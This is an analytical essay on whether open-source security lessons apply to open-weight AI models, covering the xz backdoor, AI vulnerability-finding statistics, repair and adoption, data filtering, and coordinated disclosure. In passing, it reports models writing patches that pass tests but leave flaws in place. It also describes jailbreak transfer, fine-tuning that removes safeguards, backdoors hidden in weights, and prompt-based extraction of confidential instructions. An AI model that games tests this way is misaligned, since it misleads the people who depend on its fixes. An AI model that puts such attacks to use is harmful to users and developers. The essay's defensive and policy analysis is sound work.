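**The xz backdoor** was deliberate. Lasse Collin, an unpaid developer, had long maintained xz Utils, compression tools included in most versions of Linux. From 2021 someone using the name Jia Tan sent him useful patches. Other accounts, which probably belonged to the same operation, complained that Collin was slow and pressed him to share control. By 2023 Jia Tan was publishing releases of xz, and in February 2024 published one with a hidden backdoor. On some Linux systems, the backdoor would have let anyone with a particular secret key run commands on a server through SSH, the standard tool for logging in remotely.

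The attacker expected reviewers and hid most of the malicious code in files that looked like test data. The script that activated it appeared only in the release packages, not in the public repository where people would normally check for changes. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, found the malicious code because remote log-ins were taking about half a second too long. He announced it on 29 March 2024, when it had reached only test and early-release versions of Linux.

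The xz backdoor became public two days after NTIA's 27 March deadline for comments on open weights, so anyone who commented on time, including CDT, could not have taken it into account.

Both sides can use this case. Freund could trace the problem because the software was open, but he came across it by chance. A hostile employee could plant a similar backdoor in a closed product, although a company usually knows more about its staff than Collin knew about Jia Tan. A week later, the technology lawyer Kyle Mitchell drew a different lesson in *Not The Same Security Debate*. He argued that the debate of the 1990s was about Linux as an upstart, when a flaw in it hurt few people. Linux has since become one of the most valuable targets in the world, and no single company is accountable for it. Mitchell doubted that "enough eyeballs" was still a useful way to think about security, and suggested that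 open source might have more to learn from the history of Windows.

### AI finds flaws faster than people can fix them

By 2026, AI was doing much of the searching for vulnerabilities. In April a post on the blog Open Source Security reported that people using language models to search open-source projects were finding vulnerabilities everywhere, in large and small projects. Its conclusion that "nobody was in fact looking at the code" goes too far, since people had found thousands of flaws in such projects, and a reviewer can read code and still miss a flaw. But the findings do suggest that human reviewers had covered much less than advocates of openness assumed.

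Anthropic has published unusually detailed figures on what happens next. It uses its Claude models to search open-source projects, and it counts how many of the flaws get fixed. On 2 November 2026, Anthropic (2026) gave these totals for the previous twelve months:

| Stage | Number of findings |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by AI | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed by those firms | 6,009 |
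| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

People were the bottleneck in both reviewing and patching flaws. Outside firms had reviewed only about a sixth of the possible flaws, and maintainers had patched about an eighth of those reported to them. Anthropic points out that users may not have installed those patches.

The security company VulnCheck counted far fewer fixes in a public ledger that Anthropic keeps alongside these totals. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, put the count at 217 flaws marked fixed and another 4,866 reported to maintainers. According to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), Anthropic had recorded only 15 more fixes since September.

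The ledger probably lags behind the repairs. In September, VulnCheck's Garrity (2026) had already noted in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* that the ledger showed 202 fixes when Anthropic's headline total was 421. The headline total then rose by 208 in about two months. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German article that checked VulnCheck's analysis, also found that Anthropic's figures supported only part of the criticism. But on either count, most of the flaws that maintainers knew about still had no fix.

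The backlog has also grown. Openwall (2026), which hosts a mailing list on open-source security, recorded Anthropic's totals for 22 May as 1,596 flaws reported and 97 patched. Between then and November, the share patched doubled from 6% to 12%, but the number of reported flaws without a patch rose from about 1,500 to nearly 4,500. Some of those reports were only days old, so part of the backlog is normal delay. The rest is harder to dismiss, because maintainers must investigate each report before they can fix anything, and many reports are less serious than they look. Garrity found that Claude rated 91.5% of the flaws that both it and maintainers assessed as high or critical, while maintainers gave only 51.3% of them those ratings.

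In October, Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) announced free scans for projects that ask for them. VulnCheck objected that this leaves the checking to maintainers. It noted that those who maintain curl, a widely used data-transfer tool, had rejected 19 of 34 published reports because they did not describe vulnerabilities.

AI can write patches too, but not yet reliably enough to remove the bottleneck. In *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to repair six serious and complicated flaws. They counted a patch as successful only if it closed every known way of exploiting the flaw without wrongly changing what the program does. Both models had low success rates, often fixing only some of the vulnerable code or adding a check that passed the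 tests but left the cause in place. Six flaws are a small sample, and newer models may do better. Even a perfect patch would have to reach users, which was the main problem with Log4Shell.

In Anderson's model, AI lets attackers and defenders do more testing for the same money. They gain equally only if someone fixes each flaw as soon as a defender finds it, and that assumption has become less realistic. But AI probably weakens Rescorla's case for not disclosing flaws. If many people run similar models on the same code, they are more likely to find the same flaws, which raises p, the probability of rediscovery. Garrity counted 18 flaws that projects had patched before Anthropic reported them.

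### What advocates and critics left out

Advocates wrote a lot about how many people could inspect open software, and much less about who would pay those people, who would maintain the code, and whether users would install the fixes. They could have known better, because Heartbleed had been public for nine years and Log4Shell for nearly two when Mozilla's signatories wrote that scrutiny makes technology safer. Zuckerberg's claim that open-source software had historically been more secure was also stronger than Schryen's comparison supports.

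One supporter of open models did mention the need for maintenance. *With Open Source Artificial Intelligence, Don't Forget the Lessons*, by staff of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), described the agency's reply to NTIA and argued that transparency strengthens the security of open-source software. But it warned of a "tragedy of the commons", in which everyone uses the software and too few people maintain it. It said that companies should contribute to the open-source software they use, and that the same principle applies to open models. This is a more accurate lesson from the software record than Linus's law, because the benefits of openness depend on people doing that maintenance.

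Critics mostly argued that weights differ from code, so they rarely discussed how well secrecy had worked for software. Seger and colleagues accepted that openness had helped defenders in software, and Amodei did not discuss the history. The critics left out two facts that weakened their position: nobody had shown that closed software was safer, and secrecy had failed in many cases.

Anderson described one of them. For about twenty years, banks had protected the PINs for cash machines with special processors whose design few outsiders understood. After researchers published the first attacks in late 2000, others soon found many more, and the technology became largely ineffective. The weaknesses had been there the whole time, and apparently nobody had used those years to find and fix them, though someone who favours secrecy could still count twenty years without a published attack as a good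 result.

Secrecy also made it easier for companies to leave flaws unfixed. Anderson's team had often seen vendors keep quiet about a flaw until publicity, such as a television report, forced them to release a patch. In February 2003 Citibank went to court to stop Anderson and two colleagues from discussing flaws in cash-machine systems. They published their attacks in the days before the hearing, and people downloaded their report more than 110,000 times.

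The AI searches of 2026 suggest that several companies' closed products also had a large stock of undiscovered flaws. Anthropic reported that Palo Alto Networks, a security company using one of its models, had issued a release with more than five times its usual number of patches. Microsoft expected its own releases to keep growing, and Oracle was finding and fixing flaws several times faster than before. But as KIberblick notes, Anthropic's public figures cover only open-source projects, so outsiders can't tell whether these companies are clearing their backlog faster than the volunteers are.

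## Can outsiders find and fix flaws in model weights as they do in source code?

Once Heartbleed became public, anyone could read the faulty lines of OpenSSL, find the missing length check and write a fix. The project's developers merged a fix into the official version, and website operators installed it. Critics of open weights argued that each of these steps is harder when the flaw is a harmful behaviour in a model, and at least one leading advocate conceded much of this. The critics' case is strongest when the person running the model wants the harmful behaviour, and much weaker when that person wants to remove it.

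### Four reasons to expect attackers to gain more

Seger and colleagues made a detailed version of the critics' case in 2023. They explained why openness might favour defenders in ordinary software but attackers in highly capable models, using a framework from Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe, who had studied when publishing AI research reduces misuse. Under this framework, the balance depends on whether attackers and defenders would have got the knowledge anyway, and on whether they can understand and apply it. It also depends on how many extra people will work on defences, whether good fixes exist, and how hard they are to spread.

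Seger and colleagues thought software does well on these tests. Attackers would probably find the flaws anyway, while patches are fairly easy to write, usually remove the flaw completely and reach users through automatic updates. They gave four reasons to expect a worse balance for highly capable models:

1. Anyone who has the weights can disable the safeguards against misuse, and may be able to add dangerous abilities by fine-tuning.
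2. Publication tells attackers much more about possible exploits than they could easily have discovered for themselves.
3. Research on a model's safety problems takes a lot of time and money, and the fixes are often neither simple nor easy to apply.
4. Developers can't easily make sure that improvements reach everyone who uses a model, and its flaws spread widely because people use it for so many purposes.

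They called this conclusion tentative because the balance will vary with the model, its use and the parts the developer releases, and because better defences may emerge. They also thought the models of 2023 had arguably not reached the level at which the most extreme risks begin.

Only the last two reasons are about repair. They matter because Anderson's result, that openness helps attackers and defenders equally, holds only if someone fixes each flaw immediately. The first reason is about people who have no interest in repairs, so it would hold even if volunteers fixed every flaw they found. The second reason also applies to some ordinary software. *Untangling AI Openness*, a 2026 law review article by Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, gives the example of the messaging service Signal, which publishes other code but keeps its spam filter secret because spammers would read the filter and adjust.

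Seger and colleagues also overstate how secure software is. Automatic updates did little for companies that had Log4j inside other products, and flaws in OpenBSD often took years to find. They acknowledge that downstream developers and users fail to install patches "more often than not". The difference between software and models is therefore probably smaller than their framework suggests.

### Reading the weights and locating a cause

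Unlike source code, which people write for others to read, model weights are not written by anyone. CDT, although it supported open models, told NTIA that weights are "not directly human-readable" and described them as a massive database of relationships between the words and word fragments in the training text. Withers (2024) went further in *Response to NTIA Request for Comment*, written for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. He argued that a neural network does so much in parallel, and its behaviour emerges in such complex ways, that isolating a specific bug or back door is impractical.

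Even deciding what counts as a flaw can be hard. CDT pointed out that the problems people want to find in a model are mostly poor or harmful outputs, and seldom traditional security holes. OpenSSL's developers would all have agreed that a server shouldn't leak its memory to strangers, but whether a model should answer a question about a virus depends on who is asking and what they already know.

The cause of a flaw may also lie outside the weights. Nobel and colleagues mention some models' frequent use of the word "delve", which may come from formal Nigerian English in the training data. An outsider with only the weights can do little more than guess at such a cause. In their 2026 article, Nobel and colleagues imagine a self-driving car that hits a Black woman in a wheelchair at night. Investigators would need the weights to study how the model makes decisions, but they would also need the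 training data to see whether it included enough night scenes and enough people like her, and the logs to find out whether the car detected her at all.

Some flaws are easy to trace because their causes are written in plain English. A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the developer adds to whatever a user types. xAI updated the system prompt for its chatbot Grok, telling it to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect" if it could substantiate them. Within days, Grok was calling itself "MechaHitler". Since xAI publishes Grok's system prompts, outsiders can read an instruction like this and object to it. This is close to what Raymond described, but it doesn't require open weights, since Anthropic publishes the system prompts for Claude, a closed model.

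Advocates reasonably reply that people can learn a lot from weights without being able to read them. Auditors who can only send questions to a model, in what CDT calls a black-box audit, have to guess which inputs might cause trouble, and small changes in wording can change their results. Many large models also combine several specialised models, so these auditors may test one part thoroughly and unknowingly miss another. White-box auditors, who have the weights, can examine the parts separately. Withers agreed that access to weights allows closer study and seems to help researchers discover particularly strong attacks.

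Seger and colleagues also accepted that interpretability research, which tries to explain how a model's internal calculations produce its behaviour, needs full or nearly full access. In 2023 they thought that the methods were still too immature for the largest models, and that lack of access was therefore not yet holding the research back. This argument weakens as the methods improve.

Outsiders came closest to reading source code when researchers found child sexual abuse images in the LAION data set. The researchers inspected the data that developers were using to train their models, and found a cause of misbehavior that a developer could remove before the next training run. Outsiders who have only the weights are better at showing that a model misbehaves than at explaining why.

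### Writing a fix

Seger and colleagues distinguish discrete bugs, such as interface glitches, exposed data and faulty log-in checks, from complex safety problems. Discrete bugs are usually easy to fix once found. Seger and colleagues acknowledge that outsiders can write the patches and pass them back to the developer for future versions. This is an advantage of openness, but most of these bugs are in the ordinary software around a model, which a developer could publish without the weights.

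Complex safety problems include abilities that appear unexpectedly as models get larger. Some stay hidden until a user finds the right prompt or connects the model to another program, which can happen many months after release. Seger and colleagues thought a large pool of outsiders would be very important for exploring such problems, and that openness helps more with these than with discrete bugs. This big concession is awkward for both sides because outsiders would be most useful for finding the problems they are least able to fix.

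Seger and colleagues hoped developers could get much of this help without releasing weights, for instance by giving vetted researchers special access or paying the public to report problems. The early evidence for public rewards was not encouraging. OpenAI's small trial for ChatGPT attracted more than 1,500 submissions, but the company said they contained few problems its own testers hadn't already noticed. This could mean that the testers had done a good job, or that outsiders need more access than a chat window provides to find anything new.

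A programmer who adds the missing length check to OpenSSL can be confident that this particular hole is closed. The usual fix for a model is more fine-tuning, which offers no such guarantee. According to Withers, fine-tuning for safety had largely failed to remove the underlying abilities, so a model might refuse a request while still being able to carry it out. Seger and colleagues list other obstacles:

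- Researchers don't understand how advanced models work well enough to identify the source of many failures.
- A model's output is partly random, so it is difficult to rule out every bad answer.
- Models have trouble telling legitimate text from malicious instructions that someone has hidden in it.
- Some bias comes from the training data, and it may be impossible to remove all of it.

CDT warned that training on human feedback, intended as a fix, can make matters worse by teaching a model to conceal open racism while hidden racism remains. It was discussing the research that found GPT-4 harsher toward defendants who used African American English. A software patch can also pass its tests and leave the cause in place, but a reviewer has a chance of noticing the mistake by reading the patch.

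CDT was more hopeful about research on editing models, and cited work on locating and changing individual factual associations inside a language model. Such edits resemble ordinary software patches more than fine-tuning does. But correcting one stored fact is a much narrower task than removing a tendency to judge people by their dialect.

### Merging it

Intel and AMD write the parts of Linux that support their own chips, and submit them as pull requests. Everyone who uses Linux benefits from this free labour. Nobel and colleagues argue that nobody can do the same for a model that comes with weights but no training data. In their view, contributors can't confidently propose an improvement unless they can predict how it will affect the model's behaviour, which requires understanding the data and experimenting with it.

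Maintainers would also have trouble reviewing fixes to model weights. A change to source code might be ten lines long, and a maintainer can read it before accepting it. A fine-tuned model may arrive as a new file in which billions of numbers are slightly different. The maintainer can test it but has no practical way to read it, and two fixes that work separately may interfere with each other when combined. The file would also be a good place to hide malicious changes, since nobody expects to understand weights by looking at them. The attacker behind the xz backdoor, by contrast, had to disguise malicious code as test data.

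Nobel and colleagues illustrate the difficulty of forking a model by comparing Llama with Darwin, the open-source operating system beneath Apple's macOS. Apple could build Darwin from other projects because it had their source code, but they say even a brilliant engineer outside Meta could not have turned Llama 2 into something like Llama 3, because Meta did not release its training data. Outsiders who modify a model also have to redo their work whenever the developer releases a new one, which is probably the more important problem for safety. A repair that OpenSSL's developers merge normally stays in later versions, while an outsider's repair to Llama 2 does not improve Llama 3 unless Meta acts on it.

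Their argument is a better explanation of why outsiders can't build a rival to Llama than of why they can't improve it. Outsiders don't need Meta's training data to fine-tune a safer version and publish it. A developer can also use an outsider's examples of bad behaviour in its own training without accepting any altered weights. Such examples are closer to a bug report than a pull request, and they help only if the developer has some way of receiving them. Nobel and colleagues observe that users who discover a flaw may have to ask the original developer to deal with it, much as they would with a proprietary product.

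Their two articles don't fully agree about Linus's law. The 2024 article accepts the analogy only "to some extent". The 2026 article calls the software analogy flawed, but also says that the law "applies with equal force" to open AI. The 2026 article's examples are all about investigation, and they assume access to data, logs and system prompts as well as weights. These examples support the part of the law about finding problems, but Raymond's careful wording also required someone to fix the problems.

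### Getting people to adopt it

Most people who install a security patch are protecting themselves, but Seger and colleagues pointed out that a safety update for a model often takes something away from its users. For example, someone who makes nude art with an image generator has a reason to keep the old version if the new one refuses to make it. Such users may also have a reason to keep quiet about a weakness they rely on.

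CDT conceded nearly the same thing about attackers, writing that patches may not be universally adopted, "particularly by malicious actors", because a patch to a model can suppress abilities that these people want to use. They could keep the unfixed version or make a worse one. CDT supported its doubts about the software analogy by citing the same paper by Shevlane and Dafoe that Seger and colleagues had used.

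By March 2024, a leading advocate and leading critics of open weights agreed about many of the facts but disagreed about what to do. CDT wanted more rigorous research on particular risks and warned against broad regulation based on speculation. Seger and colleagues expected that some future models would be too dangerous to release, at least at first, and wanted governments to enforce safety measures when the stakes were high enough. Someone could accept everything CDT conceded and still think current models are safe enough to publish.

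With a closed model, the developer changes its own copy and every user gets the fix. This is a large advantage, but businesses told CDT that frequent changes to closed models made it harder to keep their own products stable. A hospital that has tested a downloaded model can keep using that exact version for as long as it likes, but an attacker can also keep using it.

Advocates and critics of open weights also disagree about who gains when an attack developed on one model works on others. The attack that researchers developed on Vicuna and Llama 2 also worked on GPT-4, Google's Bard and Claude. CDT and Surman treated this as an example of open models helping make closed ones safer, while Seger and colleagues treated it as a danger because releasing one model had exposed the weaknesses of others.

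Both descriptions of the experiment are reasonable, and which matters more depends on how quickly someone can respond. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic could change their filters or retrain their models without their customers having to do anything. Meta could improve its next release, but not the copies of Llama 2 that people had already downloaded. Research on open models may therefore protect users of closed models more than users of open ones.

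### Safeguards that survive release

If repairs are unlikely to reach the people who matter most, a developer could try to release a model that doesn't need them. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) from the non-profit research group EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford tested one way to do this. They removed dangerous material from the training data so that the model would never learn it and an attacker would have nothing to uncover.

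The researchers used biology as a test case. A keyword search flagged documents that might contain knowledge relevant to biological weapons. The stricter version of the filter removed every flagged document, about 8% of the documents in the main stage of training. In the other version, a small AI model checked the flagged documents in the final stage and put back those it judged harmless. The filtering used less than 1% of the computing power needed for training. The researchers then trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, and gave them a multiple-choice test of biological knowledge that is related to weapons but harmless in itself.

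The filtered models had much less knowledge of the dangerous topics, and O'Brien and colleagues saw no loss in unrelated abilities. They then tried to add the missing knowledge through fine-tuning, but the filtering remained effective for up to 10,000 steps, where a step is one round of adjustments to the weights. Safeguards that developers add after training had typically failed within several hundred steps, and sometimes within a few dozen.

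This is the best technical answer so far to the argument about adoption, because the safeguard comes with every copy and nobody has to install it. But it has serious limits:

- **Supplied information.** The filtered models could still use dangerous information if someone put it in the prompt or let them search for it. Another safeguard helped with this, but no defence that the team tried withstood a combination of attacks.
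- **Size.** The models were small, and the team did not train them to compete with the best models of their size. A more capable model might work out some of the missing knowledge from what remained.
- **Subject.** Filtering is easiest when the dangerous knowledge appears in recognisable documents. It would probably be harder to remove the ability to attack computers from a model that people want for programming.

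Approaches other than data filtering still do badly. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 open-weight models, including five with added defences, and found that safeguards failed to persist in all of them, though it did not focus on data filtering.

Filtering training data strengthens the case for open weights, but it doesn't make Linus's law more applicable, because the developer has to filter before training. An outsider who finds too much information about viruses in a released model can't filter it out without training a new one. Outsiders can still improve the filtering method, and O'Brien and colleagues published their code and models so that others could study them.

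### What the deployer wants

Jack Cable and Aeva Black, who led open-source security work at CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, wrote the July 2024 article that warned of a "tragedy of the commons". It usefully separates harms that a model's deployer (whoever runs the model) intends from harms that the deployer does not want. Intended harms include cyberattacks and intimate images of people who have not consented. Unwanted harms include a security hole in a model that an operator of critical infrastructure uses.

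CISA's distinction differs slightly from Zuckerberg's division between intentional and unintentional harm, published six days earlier. If a stranger tricks a bank's chatbot into revealing customers' records, the stranger intends the harm but the bank does not want it. CISA's version is more useful for thinking about repairs because the bank decides whether to install them.

The software analogy mostly fails for intended harms. CISA accepted that malicious deployers will "inevitably" get around many protections. It recommended more research on limiting abuse, support for victims, and software that resists the most common attacks. Its main suggestion for the model itself was to discourage training in certain abilities, for example by filtering the data. O'Brien and colleagues published their results a year later. None of these measures depends on outsiders finding flaws in released weights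 and submitting fixes. Anyone who wants to publish a model despite such harms needs a different argument, such as that defenders will gain more than attackers or that attackers would have an equally capable model anyway.

The analogy works much better for harms that the deployer doesn't want. The weights are no easier to read, and the cause of a flaw is no easier to find. But a bank whose chatbot has a flaw wants it fixed, so the fix doesn't have to withstand an owner who is trying to remove it. The fix doesn't have to be perfect either, because the bank can add ordinary software that checks the chatbot's answers or limits which records it can reach. With the weights, the bank can also test the model on its own cases, fine-tune it and share what it learns with others who run the same model. CISA thought these harms deserved as much attention as those caused by malicious deployers, which had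 dominated the debate.

As with open-source software, the bank would still need someone to tell it about the flaw, and staff who can apply the fix and check that nothing else has broken. It would also have a problem that OpenSSL's users did not have. CISA warned that people who get weights without the training data have only a "limited ability to understand, verify, or mitigate" a model's vulnerabilities. It suggested that developers train models on public data, or in a way that the public can verify, so that others can be more confident that there are no back doors. Most developers of well-known open-weight models have not done this.

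## Does coordinated disclosure work for a model that anyone can download?

A bank that runs a downloaded model can repair some of the model's flaws, but only if somebody tells the bank about them. In software, people usually report flaws through coordinated disclosure, which starts with a private report to whoever can fix the flaw. AI researchers have proposed copying this system. It suits closed models because the company that receives the report also runs the model. The developer of an open-weight model can fix its own copy, but often doesn't know who runs the other copies.

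### The steps in software

CERT/CC's *The CERT Guide to CVD in a Nutshell* describes how the process works. CERT/CC is a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that helps researchers and companies handle reported flaws. The usual steps are:

1. **Private report.** Someone finds a flaw and tells the vendor, meaning the company or project that maintains the program. If the vendor doesn't answer, or several vendors share the flaw, the finder can go to a coordinator such as CERT/CC.
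2. **Confirmation.** The vendor reproduces the flaw and decides how urgent it is.
3. **Embargo.** Everyone who knows about the flaw keeps quiet, often for up to 90 days.
4. **Patch.** The vendor writes a fix and tests it.
5. **Public advisory.** The vendor and the finder announce the flaw and explain what users should do.
6. **Uptake.** The people who run the program install the patch.

The embargo gives the vendor time to finish a patch before attackers hear about the flaw. CERT/CC warns that a leak becomes more likely as the embargo gets longer and more people join it. If attackers are already using the flaw, that is usually a reason to publish sooner. The process is simplest for a cloud provider, which can be both the vendor and the organisation that installs the patch.

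### A compromise, and the threats behind it

During the 1990s, many hackers practised full disclosure, publishing the flaws they found for anyone to read. Goerzen and Coleman argue in *Wearing Many Hats* that this helped the hackers win acceptance as security professionals. Vendors were less enthusiastic. In *It's Time to End Information Anarchy* (2001), Scott Culp, who managed Microsoft's security response centre, blamed a year of damaging worms (programs that spread by themselves from computer to computer) on researchers who published step-by-step instructions for attacks. He said the worms used the published techniques and, in some cases, the same file names.

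Culp wanted researchers to report flaws to the vendor, wait for the patch, and then publish what users needed to know without including instructions for an attack. He admitted that vendors had released patches long before the worms appeared, sometimes a year before, and that few people had installed them. He thought this made it more important to withhold the instructions.

Schneier (2001), who would later sign Mozilla's statement on AI, replied that Microsoft was leading an effort to restrict information about flaws. But in *Cisco Harasses Security Researcher*, Schneier (2005) wrote that he and many others had championed guidelines that gave vendors a head start, since publishing a flaw also helps criminals. Later evidence supports the head start. *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* found that full disclosure made attacks spread faster and further than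 limited disclosure did. The finding doesn't show whether vendors would write patches without the threat of publicity, and Anderson's experience suggests that some would not.

Vendors made threats of their own. In July 2005, Cisco asked a court to stop the researcher Michael Lynn and the organisers of the Black Hat conference from disclosing more about its products (Loeb, 2005, *Lessons to Learn from Cisco vs. Lynn*). In *Quantifying the Pressure of Legal Risks on Third-party Vulnerability Research*, Gamero-Garrido, Savage and colleagues (2017) tried to find out how common such pressure was. They asked 75 companies for permission to test a product, and most either would not discuss it or set significant restrictions. They also surveyed more than 100 researchers, almost a quarter of whom reported legal threats or action. Researchers with a grievance may have been keener to answer, but the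 study probably missed some of them too, since two researchers who had agreed to help with it withdrew for fear of retribution from companies.

Threats against security researchers have continued. *Research Threats*, an online archive that openly sides with researchers, had listed 75 incidents by July 2026. In one, four students told FreeHour about flaws in its timetabling app, gave it 90 days to fix them and asked whether they qualified for a reward. The company took legal advice and reported the students to the police, who searched the homes of three of them. In May 2026, a researcher using the name Nightmare Eclipse published unpatched flaws in Windows along with code to exploit them. Microsoft's response mentioned its Digital Crimes Unit and possible cooperation with law enforcement, though the company later said it did not intend to take legal action over legitimate research alone. Two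 months later, Microsoft published the industry letter in favour of open weights.

### Swire's model of when disclosure helps

The legal scholar Peter Swire tried to explain why computer security experts distrust secrecy while soldiers rely on it. Swire (2004), in *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, asked how much a disclosure helps attackers and how much it helps defenders, which gives four cases:

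| | Helps defenders a lot | Helps defenders little |
|---|---|---|
| **Helps attackers little** | Open source | Public domain |
| **Helps attackers a lot** | Information sharing | Military and intelligence |

Swire thinks the main difference between the two professions is how often an attacker can try again. A hidden trap works best against someone who has never encountered it. But attackers can easily probe a firewall or a popular program over and over, and they learn something each time, so a secret defence soon stops being secret. A member of the Full Disclosure mailing list objected that Swire had failed to prove this principle and that his analogies with physical security were worthless. Swire's basic point still seems right for software that anyone can buy and test at home.

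Swire also identified three assumptions behind the open-source position: disclosure gives attackers little or no help, it leads to better defences, and it spreads those defences to others. He thought secrecy would often be more useful than open-source advocates said, because one or more of these assumptions would fail.

Under his model, the case for disclosing flaws in open weights is mixed. An attacker can test a downloaded AI model millions of times without anyone noticing, so hiding a flaw will probably not work for long, which is a reason to disclose it. But the last assumption is doubtful because a better defence may never reach most copies, so someone who finds a flaw may have no good option.

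### Shevlane and Dafoe on borrowing from software

In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) cited Swire and asked a similar question about AI research. They were responding to an argument about GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI announced in February 2019 but did not immediately release in full, because people might use it to mass-produce fake news or reviews. Seger and colleagues later borrowed Shevlane and Dafoe's framework.

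Both sides of the debate over releasing models used the language of software security. OpenAI called its approach "an experiment in responsible disclosure". A University of Washington team built Grover, a model that writes fake news, and made its code public. The team argued that malicious people could easily build their own, that defenders needed to understand the threat, and that security through obscurity doesn't work.

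Shevlane and Dafoe agreed that these arguments often hold for software flaws, which vendors can usually patch within weeks. Flaws in other fields can be harder to fix. In 2003, a computer security researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key. No fix was both cheap and complete, since owners would have had to replace their locks, and locksmiths called the researcher irresponsible.

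They expected AI misuse to be more like the case of the locks, because it often exploits ordinary human habits. Criminals had already used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive by phone. The vulnerability was people's habit of recognising one another by voice, which nobody can patch. Detectors might help, but attackers can use them too. When Grover's developers discarded the articles that their detector caught, the remaining ones were harder to detect.

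In their analysis, publication most helps people who can use a piece of knowledge but couldn't have produced it themselves, because experts don't need the help and complete novices can't use it. This is especially relevant to weights, since publishing them extends this middle group to people who can't afford to train a model.

Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would make misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than in computer security. They supported this with examples rather than measurements, and deliberately left out the economic and scientific benefits of openness. They also excluded the argument that somebody else would publish the same thing, because they wanted researchers to ask what rule the whole field should follow. Excluding it makes sense for a profession setting its norms, but is less helpful to a single company whose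 competitors have already released a similar model.

Most of their argument is about releasing something that people can misuse. Reporting a flaw in an existing model is much closer to ordinary software disclosure, although people call both "disclosure."

### The campaign for a safe harbour

Researchers who wanted to report flaws in AI models had the same legal worries as software researchers before them. In July 2023, leading AI companies promised the White House that they would encourage outsiders to find and report problems. Almost a year later, the Federation of American Scientists, a US policy group, found that few had kept the promise. By then, more than 350 researchers and advocates had signed a March 2024 open letter asking for a "safe harbor", a promise to protect people who test AI systems in good faith.

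The accompanying paper, by Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, explained the problem. The companies' terms of service prohibited many of the tests that reveal flaws, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had all suspended researchers' accounts. The paper asked companies for two commitments:

- **A legal safe harbour.** The company promises not to sue researchers who act in good faith and follow its disclosure policy. It should not be the only judge of what good faith means.
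- **A technical safe harbour.** The company tries not to suspend such researchers' accounts, and offers an independent review or appeal if it does.

In return for companies' promises of protection, researchers would report flaws promptly, avoid harming users and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. OpenAI widened its existing protections after reading a draft of the proposal. The promises would not protect researchers from criminal charges, which only governments can rule out.

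The campaign was mainly about closed models. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, a post announcing the letter, says it focuses on proprietary models, particularly those with millions of users. Longpre and colleagues also included Meta's Llama 2 in their comparison of companies' policies, and noted that researchers liked it because they could test it on their own computers without the risk of losing an account. Some legal risk remained, since Meta could withdraw a researcher's right to use the model even after the researcher had downloaded it.

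Anyone who has the weights already has most of what the technical safe harbour would provide. This is an advantage of open weights that advocates could have made more of. But a safe harbour only protects the person who finds a flaw, and someone else still has to fix it.

### Reporting schemes in 2026

Later proposals dealt with getting reports to the right people. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) recommended coordination centres that would forward each report according to its tags. Meta, for example, could subscribe to reports tagged "Llama 3.3", and a government agency to reports about cybersecurity.

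*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 12 existing reporting schemes. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google's forms cover only their own systems, while CERT/CC, CISA, the AI Incident Database and several others accept reports about any system. Only three of the 12 let people report anonymously, and eight coordinate with other organisations. The forms ask for between 7 and 53 pieces of information, but most don't ask for details that developers need, such as the exact version of the model and how the person was using it. Many AI researchers didn't know that the schemes existed.

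Longpre and colleagues responded with FLARE-AI, a single online form that can send one report to dozens of developers, agencies and databases. It accepts reports of every kind of flaw, an approach taken from "In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough", a 2025 paper with Longpre as lead author. It covers both open and closed models, and Hugging Face, which hosts many open models, was among the partners that helped develop it. The team had not yet measured whether the form leads to more reports or faster fixes. They also left to future work the flaws that spread from one model to another through fine-tuning, which are the hardest part of the problem for open weights.

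### The same flaw, reported twice

Suppose a researcher finds that hiding a certain string of characters in a document makes a model reveal confidential text from its instructions. Every business that runs the model would want to fix this.

When a researcher finds an attack on a closed model, they tell the developer, which reproduces the attack, blocks the attack string with a filter and later retrains the model. The embargo protects every customer until the filter is working, and customers don't have to do anything. The main gap is that other companies' models may have the same weakness, and Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that AI developers pass reports to their competitors.

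Now suppose the developer published the weights, and 1,000 organisations run their own fine-tuned versions. The researcher can still report the flaw to the developer, which can retrain its model and publish new weights. But those weights don't include anyone else's fine-tuning. Each organisation has to hear about the flaw, check whether its own version still has it, and either repeat its fine-tuning on the new weights or add a filter.

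The embargo is also harder to manage. If the developer warns all 1,000 organisations in advance, and each has a 0.1% chance of leaking the news, the chance of at least one leak is about 63%. If it warns nobody, the organisations and the attackers find out on the same day. Software users often find out at the same time as attackers too, but they can usually install a patch immediately. The closest equivalent for a model would be a filter that works with any version of it, which the developer could write during the embargo and publish with the advisory.

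| | Closed model | Downloaded weights |
|---|---|---|
| **Who receives the report?** | The developer | The original developer, and any other operators the researcher can identify |
| **What does the embargo protect?** | All customers, until the fix is in place | The developer's time to prepare new weights and a filter |
| **Which copies stay unfixed?** | Usually none, unless the developer keeps old versions running | Those whose operators don't hear about the flaw or don't act on it |

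Slow repairs also weaken the case for publishing the flaw at all. Under Rescorla's condition, if secret attacks would do a twentieth as much damage as public ones, publication reduces expected damage only if attackers have more than about a 95% chance of finding the flaw themselves. That chance may well be high, since attackers can search their own copy of the model for as long as they like.

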